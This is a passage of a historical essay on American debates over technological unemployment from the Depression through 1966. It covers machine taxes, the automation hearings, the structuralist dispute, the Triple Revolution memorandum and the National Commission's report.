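In the factory that halved its labour, the machine cut the cost of a unit from $100 to $80, so a tax of more than $20 a unit would have stopped the owner from installing it. A tax of $10 would have left the machine worth buying and raised $10,000 a week on 1,000 units, enough to pay each of the 50 dismissed workers $200, a third of their old wage. But the owner could then have lowered the price by only 10 percent instead of 20, so sales would have grown less and fewer workers would have got their jobs back. A machine tax therefore helps most where demand responds weakly to price, because few workers would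 be rehired even without the tax. The robot-tax proposals of the 2010s faced the same trade-off.

### The defence of the machine

Companies, engineers and scientists also campaigned to justify mechanisation, as Bix (2000) documents in *Inventing ourselves out of jobs?*. Business complained that the machine had been "libeled". Dugald Jackson's 1933 article on shorter working hours was part of this campaign. The campaign's best-known statement came from Karl Compton, a physicist and the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in the December 1938 issue of *Technology Review*.

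Compton wrote that for industry as a whole "technological unemployment is a myth", because technology had created so many new industries and had made goods cheap enough for a mass of new buyers. He admitted that individual workers could suffer badly. He was writing after nine years of high unemployment, and new industries had plainly not absorbed everyone. This weakens his case only if machines were to blame, and he had good grounds for thinking they were not the main cause. Meredith Givens, whom Bix quotes, attributed at most 10 to 15 percent of joblessness to mechanisation and the rest to "idle machines rather than the busy machines".

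The car industry was the defenders' best example. R. J. Thomas, president of the United Auto Workers, said that technical innovations had raised productivity by 134 percent between 1923 and 1939, while production had risen by 212 percent and employment by 30 percent. The figures are roughly consistent, since those increases in productivity and production imply a 33 percent rise in employment. But the lesson does not carry over to every industry, because Americans were buying their first cars in those years and had no similar appetite for more coal or cigars.

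### Older workers and pensions

The alarm had its most lasting effect on old-age pensions. Since the early 1900s, labour organisers had complained that employers threw ageing workers on the "industrial scrap heap", and by the late 1920s many people blamed machines for this. Ciafone's *The Industrial Scrap Heap* cites a New York State commission that found that 89 percent of manufacturers discriminated against applicants past middle age. The American Federation of Labor reported that employers commonly set age limits of 40 for unskilled workers and 45 for skilled ones.

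Pensions appealed to reformers both as relief for the old and as a way to share out jobs. The Townsend Plan, a popular proposal, would have paid a generous monthly sum to everyone over 60 if they spent it all within the month. Its supporters thought that with modern machines, only people between 20 and 60 needed to work, and that the pensioners' spending would revive trade. Labour witnesses made a similar case for Hugo Black's bill for a 30-hour week, arguing that industry could no longer provide full-time work for all.

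Roosevelt rejected the 30-hour week and signed the Social Security Act in 1935. An influential member of the committee that designed the act described its pensions as a plan to take men out of the labour market when they were past work. Ciafone argues that fear of technological unemployment helped to win the pensions because people of very different politics shared it. The Depression and the size of the Townsend movement probably mattered at least as much. The act left out farm and domestic workers, many of them Black, although farm jobs were disappearing fast.

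The fear did not match older workers' lives very well. In the 1930 census, 70 percent of men aged 65 to 69 reported working. Studies of earlier censuses attribute most of the apparent nineteenth-century fall in work among older people to the decline of farming.

### Two later tests

Economists in the 1930s had no good way to measure new technology separately from its effects. Productivity figures change with regulation and with how busy factories are, and a patent may take years to reach a workshop. Alexopoulos and Cohen instead counted the new books on technology that the Library of Congress catalogued for each year from 1909 to 1949. They reasoned that publishers bring out manuals when a technology goes on sale, and bring out more of them for an important one. They then estimated

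Yₜ = α + γ₀t + γ₁t² + ρYₜ₋₁ + εₜ

where Yₜ contains two numbers for year t, the logarithm of the book count and the logarithm of a measure such as employment per head. The terms in t allow for long-run trends, and ρ captures how the previous year's values of both numbers affect this year's. An unexpected jump in the book count stands for a burst of new technology, which by assumption takes a year to affect employment.

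After such a burst, unemployment fell. New car technology had the largest effect, explaining almost 30 percent of the variation in manufacturing employment over six years and almost 20 percent of the variation in the unemployment rate. Electrical technology also raised employment. The results barely changed when Alexopoulos and Cohen allowed for 1934 to 1939 being different from other years.

This is good evidence against the claim that new technology in general destroyed jobs, though it comes from only 41 yearly observations. The evidence is much less clear for factory machinery, which is what Slichter and the Technocrats had worried about. New mechanical and manufacturing technology had no clear effect on total employment. Alexopoulos and Cohen suggest that it may have created about as many jobs as it destroyed.

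Morin (2016), in *The labour market consequences of technology adoption*, used handwritten records from American concrete plants to study how they responded when electricity became cheaper. A building boom could raise demand for both power and workers, so simply comparing electricity prices with jobs would mislead. Morin therefore used the share of each state's power that came from coal. Coal power was expensive at first but became cheaper quickly as the technology improved, while hydroelectric power was already cheap and had little room to improve. States that relied on coal therefore had larger price falls for reasons unrelated to concrete. Plants also could not move to wherever power was cheapest, because concrete is heavy and hardens quickly, so they had to stay near their customers.

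Where electricity became cheaper, concrete plants used more electrical machinery per worker and produced more per worker. Their total output did not rise significantly, so they needed fewer workers. Cheaper electricity accounted for 15 percent of the fall in the industry's employment. The effect was stronger in counties where the Depression was deeper, which fits the idea that a slump pushes firms to adopt labour-saving methods they might otherwise have put off.

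Morin found technological unemployment in one industry and leaves open whether the result holds for the whole economy. People who paid less for concrete could spend the difference elsewhere, and a study of concrete plants cannot detect any jobs this created. Alexopoulos and Cohen's figures would include them. Electricity could therefore have cut employment in concrete while raising it nationally.

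### War production and Keynesian theory

The war ended the alarm. Orders for ships, aircraft and munitions turned surpluses into shortages, war industries hired workers, and the armed forces took many of the young men who had despaired of finding a job. According to Bix, attitudes had begun to shift by 1940. People had seen labour-saving machines as a threat during the Depression, but came to value them when the country needed to produce as much as possible.

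The war also tested Wallace's prediction that many of the unemployed would never work again. Employers hired them once there was enough demand, even though machines had not become any less efficient. This is strong evidence that weak spending had kept most of them out of work. It is weaker evidence about what would have happened in peacetime, when the government would buy less of the output. Fledderus and van Kleeck reported in 1944 that people feared unemployment would return when the war orders stopped.

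Meanwhile, economists had adopted a different explanation of unemployment. In his *General Theory* of 1936, Keynes argued that employment depends on aggregate demand, which can stay too low for years without correcting itself. On this view, a government can put people back to work by raising spending, whether they lost their jobs to a machine or to a slump.

Keynesian theory did not show that the market would re-employ displaced workers by itself. According to the economist Gregory Woirol's 1996 history of the debate, quoted in EconoSpeak's *The 'Technology' Trap* (2014), economists agreed in the late 1920s that the purchasing power released by cheaper goods would create new jobs. From 1933 to 1940 they agreed that flexible prices would do so. By the later 1940s they agreed that no mechanism guaranteed that displaced workers would find new jobs.

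Hans Neisser, one of the economists behind the last of these views, wrote in 1942 that traditional theory was wrong to deny permanent technological unemployment outright, but that popular opinion "vastly exaggerates" its extent. He warned that employment figures could not prove either side right, because other forces always affected them too. He compared using the figures as proof to disputing the law of gravity because few people are seen falling to the centre of the earth. By his reasoning, even full employment in wartime could not settle the theoretical question.

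According to Woirol, the debate stopped because wartime full employment and the spread of Keynesian policy removed the pessimism behind it. By the early 1950s, economists were as confident as they had been in the late 1920s, although nobody had found the automatic mechanism that would have justified their confidence.

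## 1955 to 1963: automation and the dispute over high unemployment

When Americans began to worry about machines again, they had a new word for the problem, "automation". Merriam-Webster's *automation* repeats the usual story of the word's origin from a 1963 history of the Ford Motor Company. At a staff meeting in 1947, Delmar Harder, a Ford vice president, wanted a department to study better ways of moving materials around the factory. He suggested calling it the Automated Handling Department, then "the Automation Department". The trade magazine *American Machinist* printed the word in October 1948. The story is doubtful because the historians gave no exact source, Harder later dated the word to 1936, and the dictionary's own first known use is from 1912. Ford's publicity staff nevertheless made Harder famous as "the father of automation".

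*The Rise of The Machines, 1947* (Press, 2013) quotes the historian David Hounshell on the rule the department's engineers had to follow. A device had to cost less than $3,000, which was 10 to 15 percent more than an average car worker earned in a year, and it had to pay for itself within a year. Each device therefore had to "eliminate at least one worker".

The word soon came to mean much more than moving parts between machines. Specialists reserved it for equipment that senses its own results and corrects itself, as a thermostat does, while other people used it for almost any new technology. The economist Yale Brozen reported that workers felt no threat when asked about mechanisation but seemed frightened when asked about automation. His lecture, Chicago Booth's *Don't Fear Automation…Fear the Minimum Wage* (1965), gives no figures for this. If he was right, the word itself caused some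 of the alarm recorded in polls.

### The hearings of October 1955

Congress first held hearings on automation in October 1955, before a subcommittee under Representative Wright Patman of Texas. Its members included Senator Joseph O'Mahoney, who had tried in 1940 to tax employers who used little labour. Over nine days the subcommittee heard more than twenty witnesses, including the heads of General Electric and several unions.

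One of the union leaders was Walter Reuther, president of the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a federation of unions. He had already spoken about automation to the subcommittee's parent body, the Joint Committee on the Economic Report. According to Time's *The Full Measure*, he described an engine-block line on which 41 workers did a job that had once taken 117. He warned of "mass unemployment and catastrophic depression" if the government did not plan for automation. The next day Benjamin Fairless, chairman of U.S. Steel, called such fears "just plain silly". Witnesses in 1940 had described dial telephones displacing operators around Boston, but Fairless pointed out that the number of operators in the country had risen by 159,000, or 79 percent, between 1940 and 1950. He added that manufacturing employment had grown by 73 percent in fifteen years. But his comparisons started in 1940,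 when millions of people were still out of work, so he was counting the recovery from the Depression as a result of mechanisation.

Brozen later remembered many witnesses predicting intolerable unemployment unless the country used automation wisely. The subcommittee's report, *Automation and Technological Change* (Joint Committee on the Economic Report, 1955), says that no witness opposed automation. Both descriptions are fair, because the union leaders welcomed the machines but wanted retraining, severance pay and shorter hours to go with them.

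The subcommittee's members were more worried about a threatened shortage of scientists, technicians and skilled workers, and about how many engineers the Soviet Union was training. They saw no need for broad new laws. They thought it most important to keep the economy prosperous, so that people who lost one job could find another. But they worried about places such as Altoona, Pennsylvania, where the railways' change to diesel engines had left lasting unemployment. They also warned that a recession could "greatly magnify the adjustment pains", since the labour force was growing by more than 750,000 people a year, and these new workers would need jobs as well as those displaced by machines.

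Jobs were plentiful, and the hearings caused little public alarm, but experts and officials kept writing about automation. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (1964) listed among its publications an annotated bibliography on the subject that described more than 500 books, articles, speeches and other items, most from after 1956. Some of that writing must have come after the next recession.

### The "automation jobless"

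Recessions came in 1957–58 and 1960–61, and each time the economy recovered, unemployment settled at a higher level than before. It had been 2 or 3 percent before the recession of 1953 and about 4 percent in the boom of 1956. It then stayed above 5 percent even in good years, and Akst (2013) notes in *Automation Anxiety* that it reached 7 percent at one point in the early 1960s.

By early 1961, 5.4 million Americans were out of work. In Time's *The Automation Jobless*, Illinois's labour director blamed automation for most of the state's 315,000 unemployed, and a business expert called it the nation's second most important problem, after peace. The magazine admitted that nobody had yet separated the jobs lost to machines from those lost to the slump. Its figures for particular industries included these:

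| Industry | Output or capacity | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals, since 1956 | Output up 27 percent | Production jobs down 3 percent |
| Steel, since 1955 | Capacity up 20 percent | 17,000 fewer workers needed at full capacity |
| Meatpacking, since 1956 | Output up 3 percent | 28,000 fewer |
| Cars, 1955 to November 1960 | No figure | 746,000 down to 614,000 |
| Bakeries, 1954 to 1960 | No figure | 174,000 down to 163,000 |

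The steel figure is the strongest evidence because it compares the number of workers the mills would need at full capacity, which excludes the effect of the slump. The car figure is much weaker because it compares a record year with a month in a recession. Many of the 132,000 lost jobs had gone because people were buying fewer cars. Still, Reuther had given his warning in the industry's best year for jobs, and car workers who remembered it in 1961 had reason to think he was right.

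Elmer Holland, a Democratic congressman from Pennsylvania, told Time that the problem was less the worker who was fired than "the worker who is not hired". Banks installing machines to process cheques were laying nobody off, but they expected to grow a great deal without taking on more staff. The Bell telephone companies handled 50 percent more calls than ten years earlier with only 10 percent more employees. In the 1930s Irving Kaplan had struggled to decide which dismissed workers counted as technologically unemployed. When companies dismissed nobody, there was no way to count the people affected, and those just leaving school were the most likely to suffer.

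Some striking examples of automation could explain little of the unemployment. In 1963 *Life* magazine photographed a machine tool called the Milwaukee-Matic with the 18 workers it could replace. Akst notes that there were 180 of these machines in the country. If each had replaced 18 people, the total would have been 3,240, less than a tenth of one percent of those unemployed in 1961. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that technology had eliminated more than a million manufacturing jobs between 1953 and 1959. Commentary's *Automation and the State* contrasts this with the 4.3 million jobs that the economy added outside farming between 1957 and 1963, some of them in government. Both figures can be true, since factories can cut jobs while the rest of the economy adds them.

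### James Boggs and the speed-up

James Boggs, a Black revolutionary who worked on the line at Chrysler in Detroit, doubted that displaced workers would find other jobs. In *The Challenge of Automation* (1963), he wrote that farmers displaced by machines in the 1920s could find factory work in the cities, but workers displaced by automation had "nowhere to go" because industry could already make everything that customers would buy. He also dismissed retraining because he thought new machines would take over the new jobs while people were still learning them. He said a computer could now turn an engineer's idea into a blueprint from a tape recording, a job that had once required three draftsmen.

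The growth in jobs outside farming counts against Boggs's claim that displaced workers had nowhere to go. But few of the new jobs were in Detroit car plants, and he expected Black workers to lose their jobs first.

Much of his chapter, though, describes a rising pace of work and men who accepted overtime while their former coworkers had no jobs. Unemployed workers picketed their own union for agreeing to the overtime. A plant that runs overtime has work for more people than it employs, so machines alone cannot explain why those men were unemployed.

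In the 2021 book *Labor's End*, the historian Jason Resnikoff argues more generally that the word "automation" often concealed speed-up and harder work, and that managers could do this because almost everyone after the war, union leaders included, thought of new technology as progress. Evidence from Ford, where the word originated, supports this. According to Bunk's *The Automation Myth*, Harder's plans for the company relied mainly on nineteenth-century technology meant to make the production line run faster.

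Speed-up cannot account for everything that people called automation. In 1960 the Census Bureau used 50 people for tabulations that had taken 4,100 in 1950, a reduction far too large to come from making people work faster. Boggs, who had to keep up with the line himself, still thought that machines would soon do away with most factory and clerical work. Resnikoff's point matters more for the remedy than for the number of jobs. If a plant gets a fifth more out of each worker, whether from a machine or a faster line, it needs fewer workers for the same output. But a union can bargain over the speed of a line, and retraining would not slow it.

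### Kennedy and the training act

In June 1960, seeking union support before he became president, John F. Kennedy called the problems of automation national ones that needed government leadership (*Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy at the AFL-CIO Convention*). His best-known statement on the subject came at a news conference on 14 February 1962 (*The President's News Conference*, 1962). A reporter said that, by the Labor Department's estimate, machines replaced about 1.8 million jobholders a year, and asked how urgent the problem was. Kennedy replied that the country had to find 25,000 new jobs every week for ten years, for displaced workers and for those entering the labour market. He called full employment in an age of automation "the major domestic challenge, really, of the sixties".

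These numbers are inconsistent, because 25,000 jobs a week is 1.3 million a year, too few even for the 1.8 million displaced workers, before counting new workers. The 1.8 million figure probably did not come from a count of people who had lost their jobs. Brozen complained that it assumed a fixed amount of work, and his data support him. There were about 68 million jobs in 1962, and output per hour had tripled since 1919, a rise of about 2.6 percent a year. At that rate, a year's productivity growth would have made 1.8 million workers unnecessary if output had stood still. Because output was growing, machines displaced far fewer people than that. Kennedy partly made this point when he said that a growing economy could absorb the 1.8 million, though industries such as steel and coal might have "special structural unemployment".

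President Kennedy's advisory committee of union leaders, employers and others proposed retraining, better employment offices, public works and possibly tax cuts and shorter hours, according to his *Statement by the President on Receiving Report on Automation*. Two members dissented. Kennedy had little patience with shorter hours in practice, and was indignant when a group of electrical workers won a 25-hour week. A writer in Dissent called him naive for this in *Cybernation*, and expected the real question before long to be whether industrial workers would have any hours of work at all. The article took its title from a pamphlet by Donald Michael, who used the word for automation directed by computers.

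Congress chose to retrain unemployed workers. Holland's Subcommittee on Unemployment and the Impact of Automation held hearings on a training bill, and the House Education and Labor Committee published them as *Manpower utilization and training* (1961). The Manpower Development and Training Act of 1962 paid for courses and gave many of the trainees an allowance while they studied. The appropriation was small, and Killingsworth (1979), in *Structural unemployment without quotation marks*, puts it at about $130 million, or $72 for each of the 1.8 million workers whom machines supposedly displaced in a year.

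### Structural change or too little spending

Charles Killingsworth, a labour economist at Michigan State University, was the best-known of the "structuralists", who thought that the training programme addressed the main problem. The president's Council of Economic Advisers, under Walter Heller, opposed them. Robert Solow of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology took the Council's side in his lectures, *The nature and sources of unemployment in the United States* (1964). Both camps accepted that machines were changing the economy and harming some workers, but they disagreed about why each recovery left more people out of work than the one before.

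Killingsworth argued that technology and other changes had "twisted" the demand for labour. Farms needed far fewer people, while schools, hospitals and research laboratories needed many more, so demand fell for workers with little schooling and rose for those with a lot. Most people had adapted, but the number who had not was growing. His main evidence was that unemployment had risen among less-educated workers while it fell among the better educated. A shortage of spending alone should have raised it for both.

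The Council said that structural unemployment had always existed and had not grown since the war. It blamed high unemployment on "fiscal drag". People pay a larger share of their income in tax as they earn more, so in each recovery the government's revenue rose faster than its spending. This took money out of the economy and stopped the recovery before everyone had found work. The Council's remedy was a large tax cut, which ended up at $13 billion. It expected the cut to create jobs for the unemployed, though they would get no refund, and to help the groups and places with the most unemployment the most.

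The Council relied on a 1961 study by Edward Kalachek for the Joint Economic Committee of Congress. Kalachek reasoned that if machines had caused the high unemployment since mid-1957, it should be unusually concentrated among manual workers and in goods-producing industries. He used the pattern of 1948 to 1957 to calculate each group's expected unemployment rate in 1960, given the national rate. Most of the groups that seemed vulnerable to technology had lower rates than expected.

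Killingsworth, himself a structuralist, protested that no structuralist had ever claimed that the trouble began suddenly in 1957, or that spending had been adequate since then. His objection is a good one. If the twist had been building up since the war, the figures for 1948 to 1957 already contained part of it, and its continuation at the same pace would not have looked unusual. "Manual workers" was also a crude category, since it grouped toolmakers with labourers who had very little schooling.

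Brozen offered a third explanation, blaming unemployment among the unskilled on minimum wages, which had risen from 29 percent of average factory pay in 1949 to 51 percent in 1963. Unemployment rates by schooling could not by themselves show whether he or Killingsworth was right, since a higher minimum wage and a fall in demand for unskilled workers would both raise their unemployment.

But the Council and Killingsworth expected different things from a tax cut. Imagine a labour force of 400 less-educated and 600 better-educated people. Employers have jobs for 352 of the less-educated and 594 of the better-educated, so unemployment is 12 percent among the less-educated, 1 percent among the better-educated and 5.4 percent overall. A tax cut then raises spending, and employers want two better-educated workers for every less-educated one. After nine hires, no better-educated workers are left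 to hire, and overall unemployment is still 4.5 percent. If Killingsworth was right, employers would then bid against each other for better-educated workers, and wages and prices would rise.

Heller (1963), in *Statement Before the Subcommittee on Employment and Manpower*, told senators that employers would instead train the people they could get, and that less-educated workers would have more reason to study once jobs were available. In the example, five more of these workers would find work, and unemployment would fall to 4 percent. Killingsworth replied that economists who had studied actual labour markets found them slow and inflexible, and that employers almost never redesigned jobs in peacetime to suit the workers available.

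When Heller testified in October 1963, unemployment was 5.6 percent. The Council predicted that the tax cut alone would bring it down to 4 percent. Killingsworth predicted that shortages of skilled labour would push up prices before unemployment fell that far. The government was proposing to spend about a hundred times as much on the tax cut as on training, and Congress passed the tax cut early in 1964.

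## 1964 to 1966: the Triple Revolution memorandum and the National Commission

On 22 March 1964, less than a month after the tax cut became law, a group of writers, academics and activists sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum, with copies to the leaders of both parties in Congress. The group, which called itself the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution, argued that ordinary measures against unemployment were bound to fail. It expected computers and automatic machines to need so few workers that most people could no longer rely on a job for their income, and it urged the government to guarantee everyone an income instead.

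According to Dissent's *The Triple Revolution*, three men prepared the statement. W. H. Ferry was vice-president of the Fund for the Republic, a foundation that ran a research centre in Santa Barbara, California. Gerard Piel published *Scientific American*, and Robert Theobald was an economist who wanted a guaranteed income. The printed version carried 34 names, including the chemist Linus Pauling, the socialist leader Norman Thomas, the civil rights organiser Bayard Rustin, and Tom Hayden and Todd Gitlin of Students for a Democratic Society (SDS). James Boggs also signed, as did Ralph Helstein, whose union represented the meatpackers who had been losing jobs since 1956. Few signers were economists. The best known of these, Gunnar Myrdal of Sweden, added that he agreed broadly, "though not entirely so".

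### How the three revolutions fitted together

The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) described three changes that reinforced one another. Cybernation, the combination of computers and self-regulating machines, would allow almost unlimited output with less and less labour. Nuclear weapons had made wars impossible to win. People everywhere were demanding full human rights, most visibly in the American civil rights movement.

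Military and space spending took a tenth of the national product. The signers estimated that it employed 6 to 8 million people directly and at least as many indirectly. They argued that if war no longer made sense, the government would eventually cut that spending and expose the unemployment it had hidden. Black Americans were demanding jobs just as machines were eliminating them. The signers called promises of jobs "a cruel and dangerous hoax" on black and white workers whose age or poor schooling made them vulnerable to automation.

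The signers' central argument was about buying power. Most people could buy things only because they had jobs. A worker displaced by a machine went on relief and bought very little, so other firms sold less and laid off workers too. According to the theory of compensation, the money saved by the machine would be spent elsewhere and create new jobs. The signers agreed that the country had plenty of unmet needs, such as schools and housing, but they thought the economy had no reliable way to turn those needs into wages. They therefore wanted the government to replace the patchwork of relief and unemployment insurance with "an adequate income as a matter of right", though they named no amount.

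For the transition, "The Triple Revolution" proposed training 100,000 more teachers a year, building up to a million low-cost homes a year and spending at least $2 billion a year on public works. It also proposed that the government use its licensing powers to control the speed of cybernation, much as the industry codes of 1933 had restricted new machinery. By its own estimate, the public works would create 300,000 to 400,000 jobs, enough for at most one in twenty of the people it counted as jobless. Theobald and Boggs dissented in a footnote because they expected machines to take any new jobs of the usual kind, a view more consistent with the rest of the memorandum than the programme was.

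### The Committee's figures

Output per hour rose by more than 3.5 percent a year from 1961 to 1963, faster than the postwar average, and the signers took this as proof that a new era had begun in 1960. But the economy was recovering from a recession in those years, and output per hour usually rises quickly in a recovery because firms make fuller use of the staff they kept through the downturn. Wesley Mitchell had warned in 1929 against measuring productivity growth from a bad year.

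The signers also claimed that private industry "through its own efforts" had provided only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million jobs added between 1957 and 1962. They said well over half of the new jobs were in the public sector, mostly in teaching. That leaves up to two million private jobs that they did not credit to industry's own efforts, presumably because government orders paid for them.

The best figures in "The Triple Revolution" were about who was out of work. Unemployment was about 15 percent among teenagers and 30 percent among black teenagers, and black workers were more than twice as likely as white workers to be unemployed at every level of education. The signers estimated that 8 million people without jobs wanted work, twice the official count, which left out people who had stopped looking. They cited the falling share of people in the labour force as evidence. This share also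 falls when young people stay longer in school and older workers retire earlier, so it does not measure discouragement alone.

### The response

Lee White, a White House lawyer, replied politely two weeks later. He listed what Johnson was already doing, including the new programmes against poverty, and promised that officials would consider the Committee's views thoughtfully, but he did not mention the guaranteed income.

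Robert Cunningham, a philosopher at the University of San Francisco who had seen Ferry's file of clippings, wrote in the conservative journal *Modern Age* that more than 500 newspapers and magazines had covered the memorandum within about a year. The *Wall Street Journal* headlined its editorial "Program For A Frightening Future", and the *New York Herald Tribune* used "Just Roll Around Heaven All Day". *Life* (1964) called the signers "far-out thinkers" but conceded that most people might one day have to ask what work was for. Ferry complained that readers thought the Committee wanted a nation of people who cashed government cheques, drank beer and watched television.

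On the left, Monthly Review's *Beyond Automation* (1964) accepted the analysis but held that capitalism could never separate income from work. Civil rights leaders were divided. Rustin had signed a statement that dismissed the promise of jobs, while Whitney Young of the National Urban League still saw full employment as the only route to equality. Martin Luther King spoke of a "triple revolution" in his last Sunday sermon, in March 1968.

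Cunningham made the fullest case against the memorandum. He accused the signers of treating machines as if they were free. The economist Yale Brozen had estimated that automating American manufacturing as far as possible would cost $2.5 trillion, when firms were spending about $15 billion a year on plant and equipment. At that rate, it would take more than 160 years. This is a strong objection to the Committee's timetable, but it depends on prices. Brozen thought full automation would become possible if its cost fell below a sixth of the current level, though he considered such a fall unlikely in the foreseeable future.

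West Germany was better evidence. Output per worker was growing faster there than in the United States, yet employers were so short of labour that they were bringing in unskilled workers from Turkey who could not speak German. There were six vacancies for every unemployed person. Fast-rising productivity alone therefore did not explain why unskilled Americans were out of work.

Robert Heilbroner, an economist who had signed the printed version, worried that people would run out of things to buy. Akst describes Heilbroner's quarrel with Herbert Simon, a computing pioneer who had predicted that the average family would earn $28,000 in 1966 dollars soon after the year 2000. Heilbroner pointed out that the same growth rate would give families $224,000 in a hundred years, and thought demand would reach a ceiling by then, if not much sooner. Simon replied that people would find sensible ways to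 spend the money, given a little warning. Family incomes grew much more slowly than Simon expected, but families had no trouble spending what they earned.

Theobald was famous for only a short time. His book *Free Men and Free Markets* (1963) proposed a "Due Income" for everyone, and he asked how people could find purpose and a right to resources, rather than how to find them all jobs. Shiller plots his fame against that of Kenneth Arrow and Paul Samuelson, two of the century's leading economists. Theobald's line climbs steeply, briefly passes both of theirs, and drops almost as fast, which Shiller reads as a typical epidemic curve. But the curve tracks only Theobald, and the idea of a guaranteed income outlasted his fame because people took it up for quite different reasons.

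### The National Commission

Johnson had already asked Congress for a commission on automation when the memorandum arrived, and the Committee's covering letter commended the idea. Johnson's *Letter to the President of the Senate and to the Speaker* acknowledged that Congress had been giving the subject considerable attention. The record of a U.S. Senate (1964) hearing on the bill includes letters from the AFL-CIO, the main federation of unions, and from the Chamber of Commerce. *Confronting Automation*, by the historian Andrew Meade McGee, describes a growing "automation panic" and an administration that turned to economists for authoritative guidance.

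Johnson signed the law creating the National Commission on 19 August 1964. Congress asked the commission to assess the pace of technological change, forecast which workers would lose their jobs over the next ten years, identify public needs that new technology could meet, and recommend what governments, employers and unions should do. A ten-year forecast could test the Ad Hoc Committee's claims, because its members had insisted that the crisis was already beginning. The ten-year limit also meant that the commission did not have to judge whether machines might eventually replace most workers.

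The commission's fourteen members, none of whom had signed the memorandum, met for two days a month from January 1965. Howard Bowen, an economist and university president, was chairman. Walter Reuther and two other union leaders sat alongside business executives, including Thomas Watson of IBM, who took no part in recommendations about computers because his company sold them. Whitney Young and the sociologist Daniel Bell were also members. The only other economist was Robert Solow, who had publicly sided with Kennedy's economic advisers against Charles Killingsworth.

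The National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress (1966), in *Technology and the American Economy*, rejected the idea that the country was on the verge of a glut of productivity. Output per hour in the private economy had grown by 2 percent a year in the 35 years before the end of the Second World War and by 3.2 percent a year from 1947 to 1965, fast enough to double in a little over twenty years. But without farming the rates were 2 and 2.5 percent. More than half of the acceleration therefore came from farms, where output per hour was rising by 5.7 percent a year, and from people leaving them. Tractors, harvesters and fertiliser contributed far more to these changes than computers did.

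The members also examined how quickly inventions spread. In a study of 20 major innovations, the average time from discovery to commercial use had fallen from 37 years in the early twentieth century to 14 after 1945. They concluded that any invention likely to significantly affect the economy within ten years must already be visible, and they saw nothing that would cause a sharp break.

The National Commission wrote that "the basic fact is that technology eliminates jobs, not work." In its view, machines largely determined which people lost their jobs and where, while total demand determined how many people were unemployed and for how long.

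This conclusion rests on the same arithmetic that Irving Kaplan had used in the 1930s, with an allowance for falling working hours. For the late 1960s the members expected productivity to grow by 2.8 percent a year and the labour force by 1.9 percent, with hours falling by 0.3 or 0.4 percent. Output would therefore have to grow by about 4.4 percent a year to keep unemployment from rising. The economy had seldom grown faster than 3.5 percent a year for long.

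From 1953 to 1960 output grew by only 2.4 percent a year. According to the Commission, another 0.4 percentage points a year would have kept unemployment from rising. That shortfall would have gone unnoticed in a single year, but over seven years it adds up to about 2.8 points, roughly the rise in unemployment from 2.9 percent in 1953 to 5.6 percent in 1960.

The members acknowledged that slower productivity growth would have closed the gap just as well. They blamed weak demand because a government could raise it without making the country poorer, whereas holding back productivity would hurt everyone's living standards. That is a good reason to prefer raising demand as a remedy, but it is less conclusive as an explanation of the cause, since the gap depended on both productivity and demand.

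### Public jobs and an income floor

The Commission's members sorted people by how easily they could find work. They thought keeping total demand high would be enough for those with usable skills. For people employers still passed over, they proposed 500,000 public service jobs in hospitals, schools, parks and similar places, at an initial cost of about $2 billion. They estimated that such services could eventually use 5.3 million people.

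The commission wanted an income floor for people who could not work or should not have to. Existing relief fell by a dollar for every dollar a family earned, so a parent gained nothing from a small job. The commission asked Congress to study a "minimum income allowance" or negative income tax, which the economist Milton Friedman and others had proposed. Time's *Poverty* explains Friedman's version, in which the government would set a minimum of $3,000 a year for a family of four and pay half of any shortfall. A family with no earnings would get $1,500. A family that earned $1,000 would get another $1,000, leaving it $500 better off than if no one had worked. Estimates of the cost of the various schemes ran from $2 billion to more than $20 billion a year.

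Both proposals were called a "guaranteed income," but the Ad Hoc Committee wanted to break the link between jobs and income for everyone, while the Commission wanted to keep it for anyone who could work.

Reuther and the other union members, joined by Young and Anna Rosenberg Hoffman, complained that the text lacked urgency. Two businessmen thought it gave technology too little credit. A critic in The New York Review of Books made a deeper objection by imagining a commission of horses that met in 1907. It would have found employment rising steadily, hours falling and more oats per head, and recommended spending more to create jobs for the growing number of horses. But the car, the truck and the tractor then arrived, and no amount of spending could have saved the horses' jobs.

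The critic did not expect people to let this happen, since they can vote. The point was that an economy can have enough demand to sell everything it makes even when machines make most of it, and the question then is who owns the machines. The fable exposes a gap in the Commission's reasoning, because the members had shown that technology had not yet eliminated work but wrote as if it never could. It does not refute their evidence, which came from decades when machines still needed a great many operators. Conversable Economist judges that the Commission's sentence about jobs and work held for the 1960s, and that economists now disagree about whether it will continue to hold.

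### The tax cut, Vietnam and the end of the alarm

By the time the critic was writing, in December 1966, automation had already become something that "was the topic of the day". The members of the Commission had themselves noticed that public concerns had changed during their year of work. Unemployment had fallen at every stage:

| Date | Event | Unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | Yearly average before the tax cut | 5.7 percent |
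| Early 1964 | The tax cut takes effect | 5.4 percent |
| August 1964 | Congress creates the Commission | 5.1 percent |
| End of 1965 | The war in Vietnam is intensifying | 4.1 percent |
| February 1966 | The Commission reports | 4.0 percent |
| 1966 | Yearly average, with war spending rising | 3.8 percent |

By the end of 1965, unemployment had fallen by 1.6 of the eventual 1.9 percentage points, while military spending had only begun to climb. Orders for the Vietnam War probably caused some of the fall in late 1965, but little of the improvement up to the middle of that year. The 1964 tax cut is the most likely cause of that earlier improvement, though the economy had already been growing faster since 1960 than in the late 1950s.

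The draft also took young men out of the civilian labour force, which lowers unemployment without creating civilian jobs. The armed forces grew by about 440,000 between mid-1965 and mid-1966. Even if all of these men would otherwise have been unemployed, adding them to the 2.9 million people then out of work would raise the 1966 rate only from 3.8 to about 4.4 percent. So the draft could directly account for less than a third of the fall since 1963. This estimate leaves out students who stayed in college to avoid the draft.

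The most useful evidence on the 1963 dispute is who found work. During 1965 unemployment fell most among the least educated, from 7.6 to 5.9 percent for workers with eight years of schooling or less, compared with 4.8 to 4.1 percent for high school graduates and 1.5 to 1.4 percent for college graduates. If Killingsworth was right, a tax cut should have helped the better educated first and left the rest behind. The Commission explained the pattern by comparing the labour market to a queue, with employers hiring from the front and reaching the people at the back only when they need more staff. The Council of Economic Advisers had predicted much the same.

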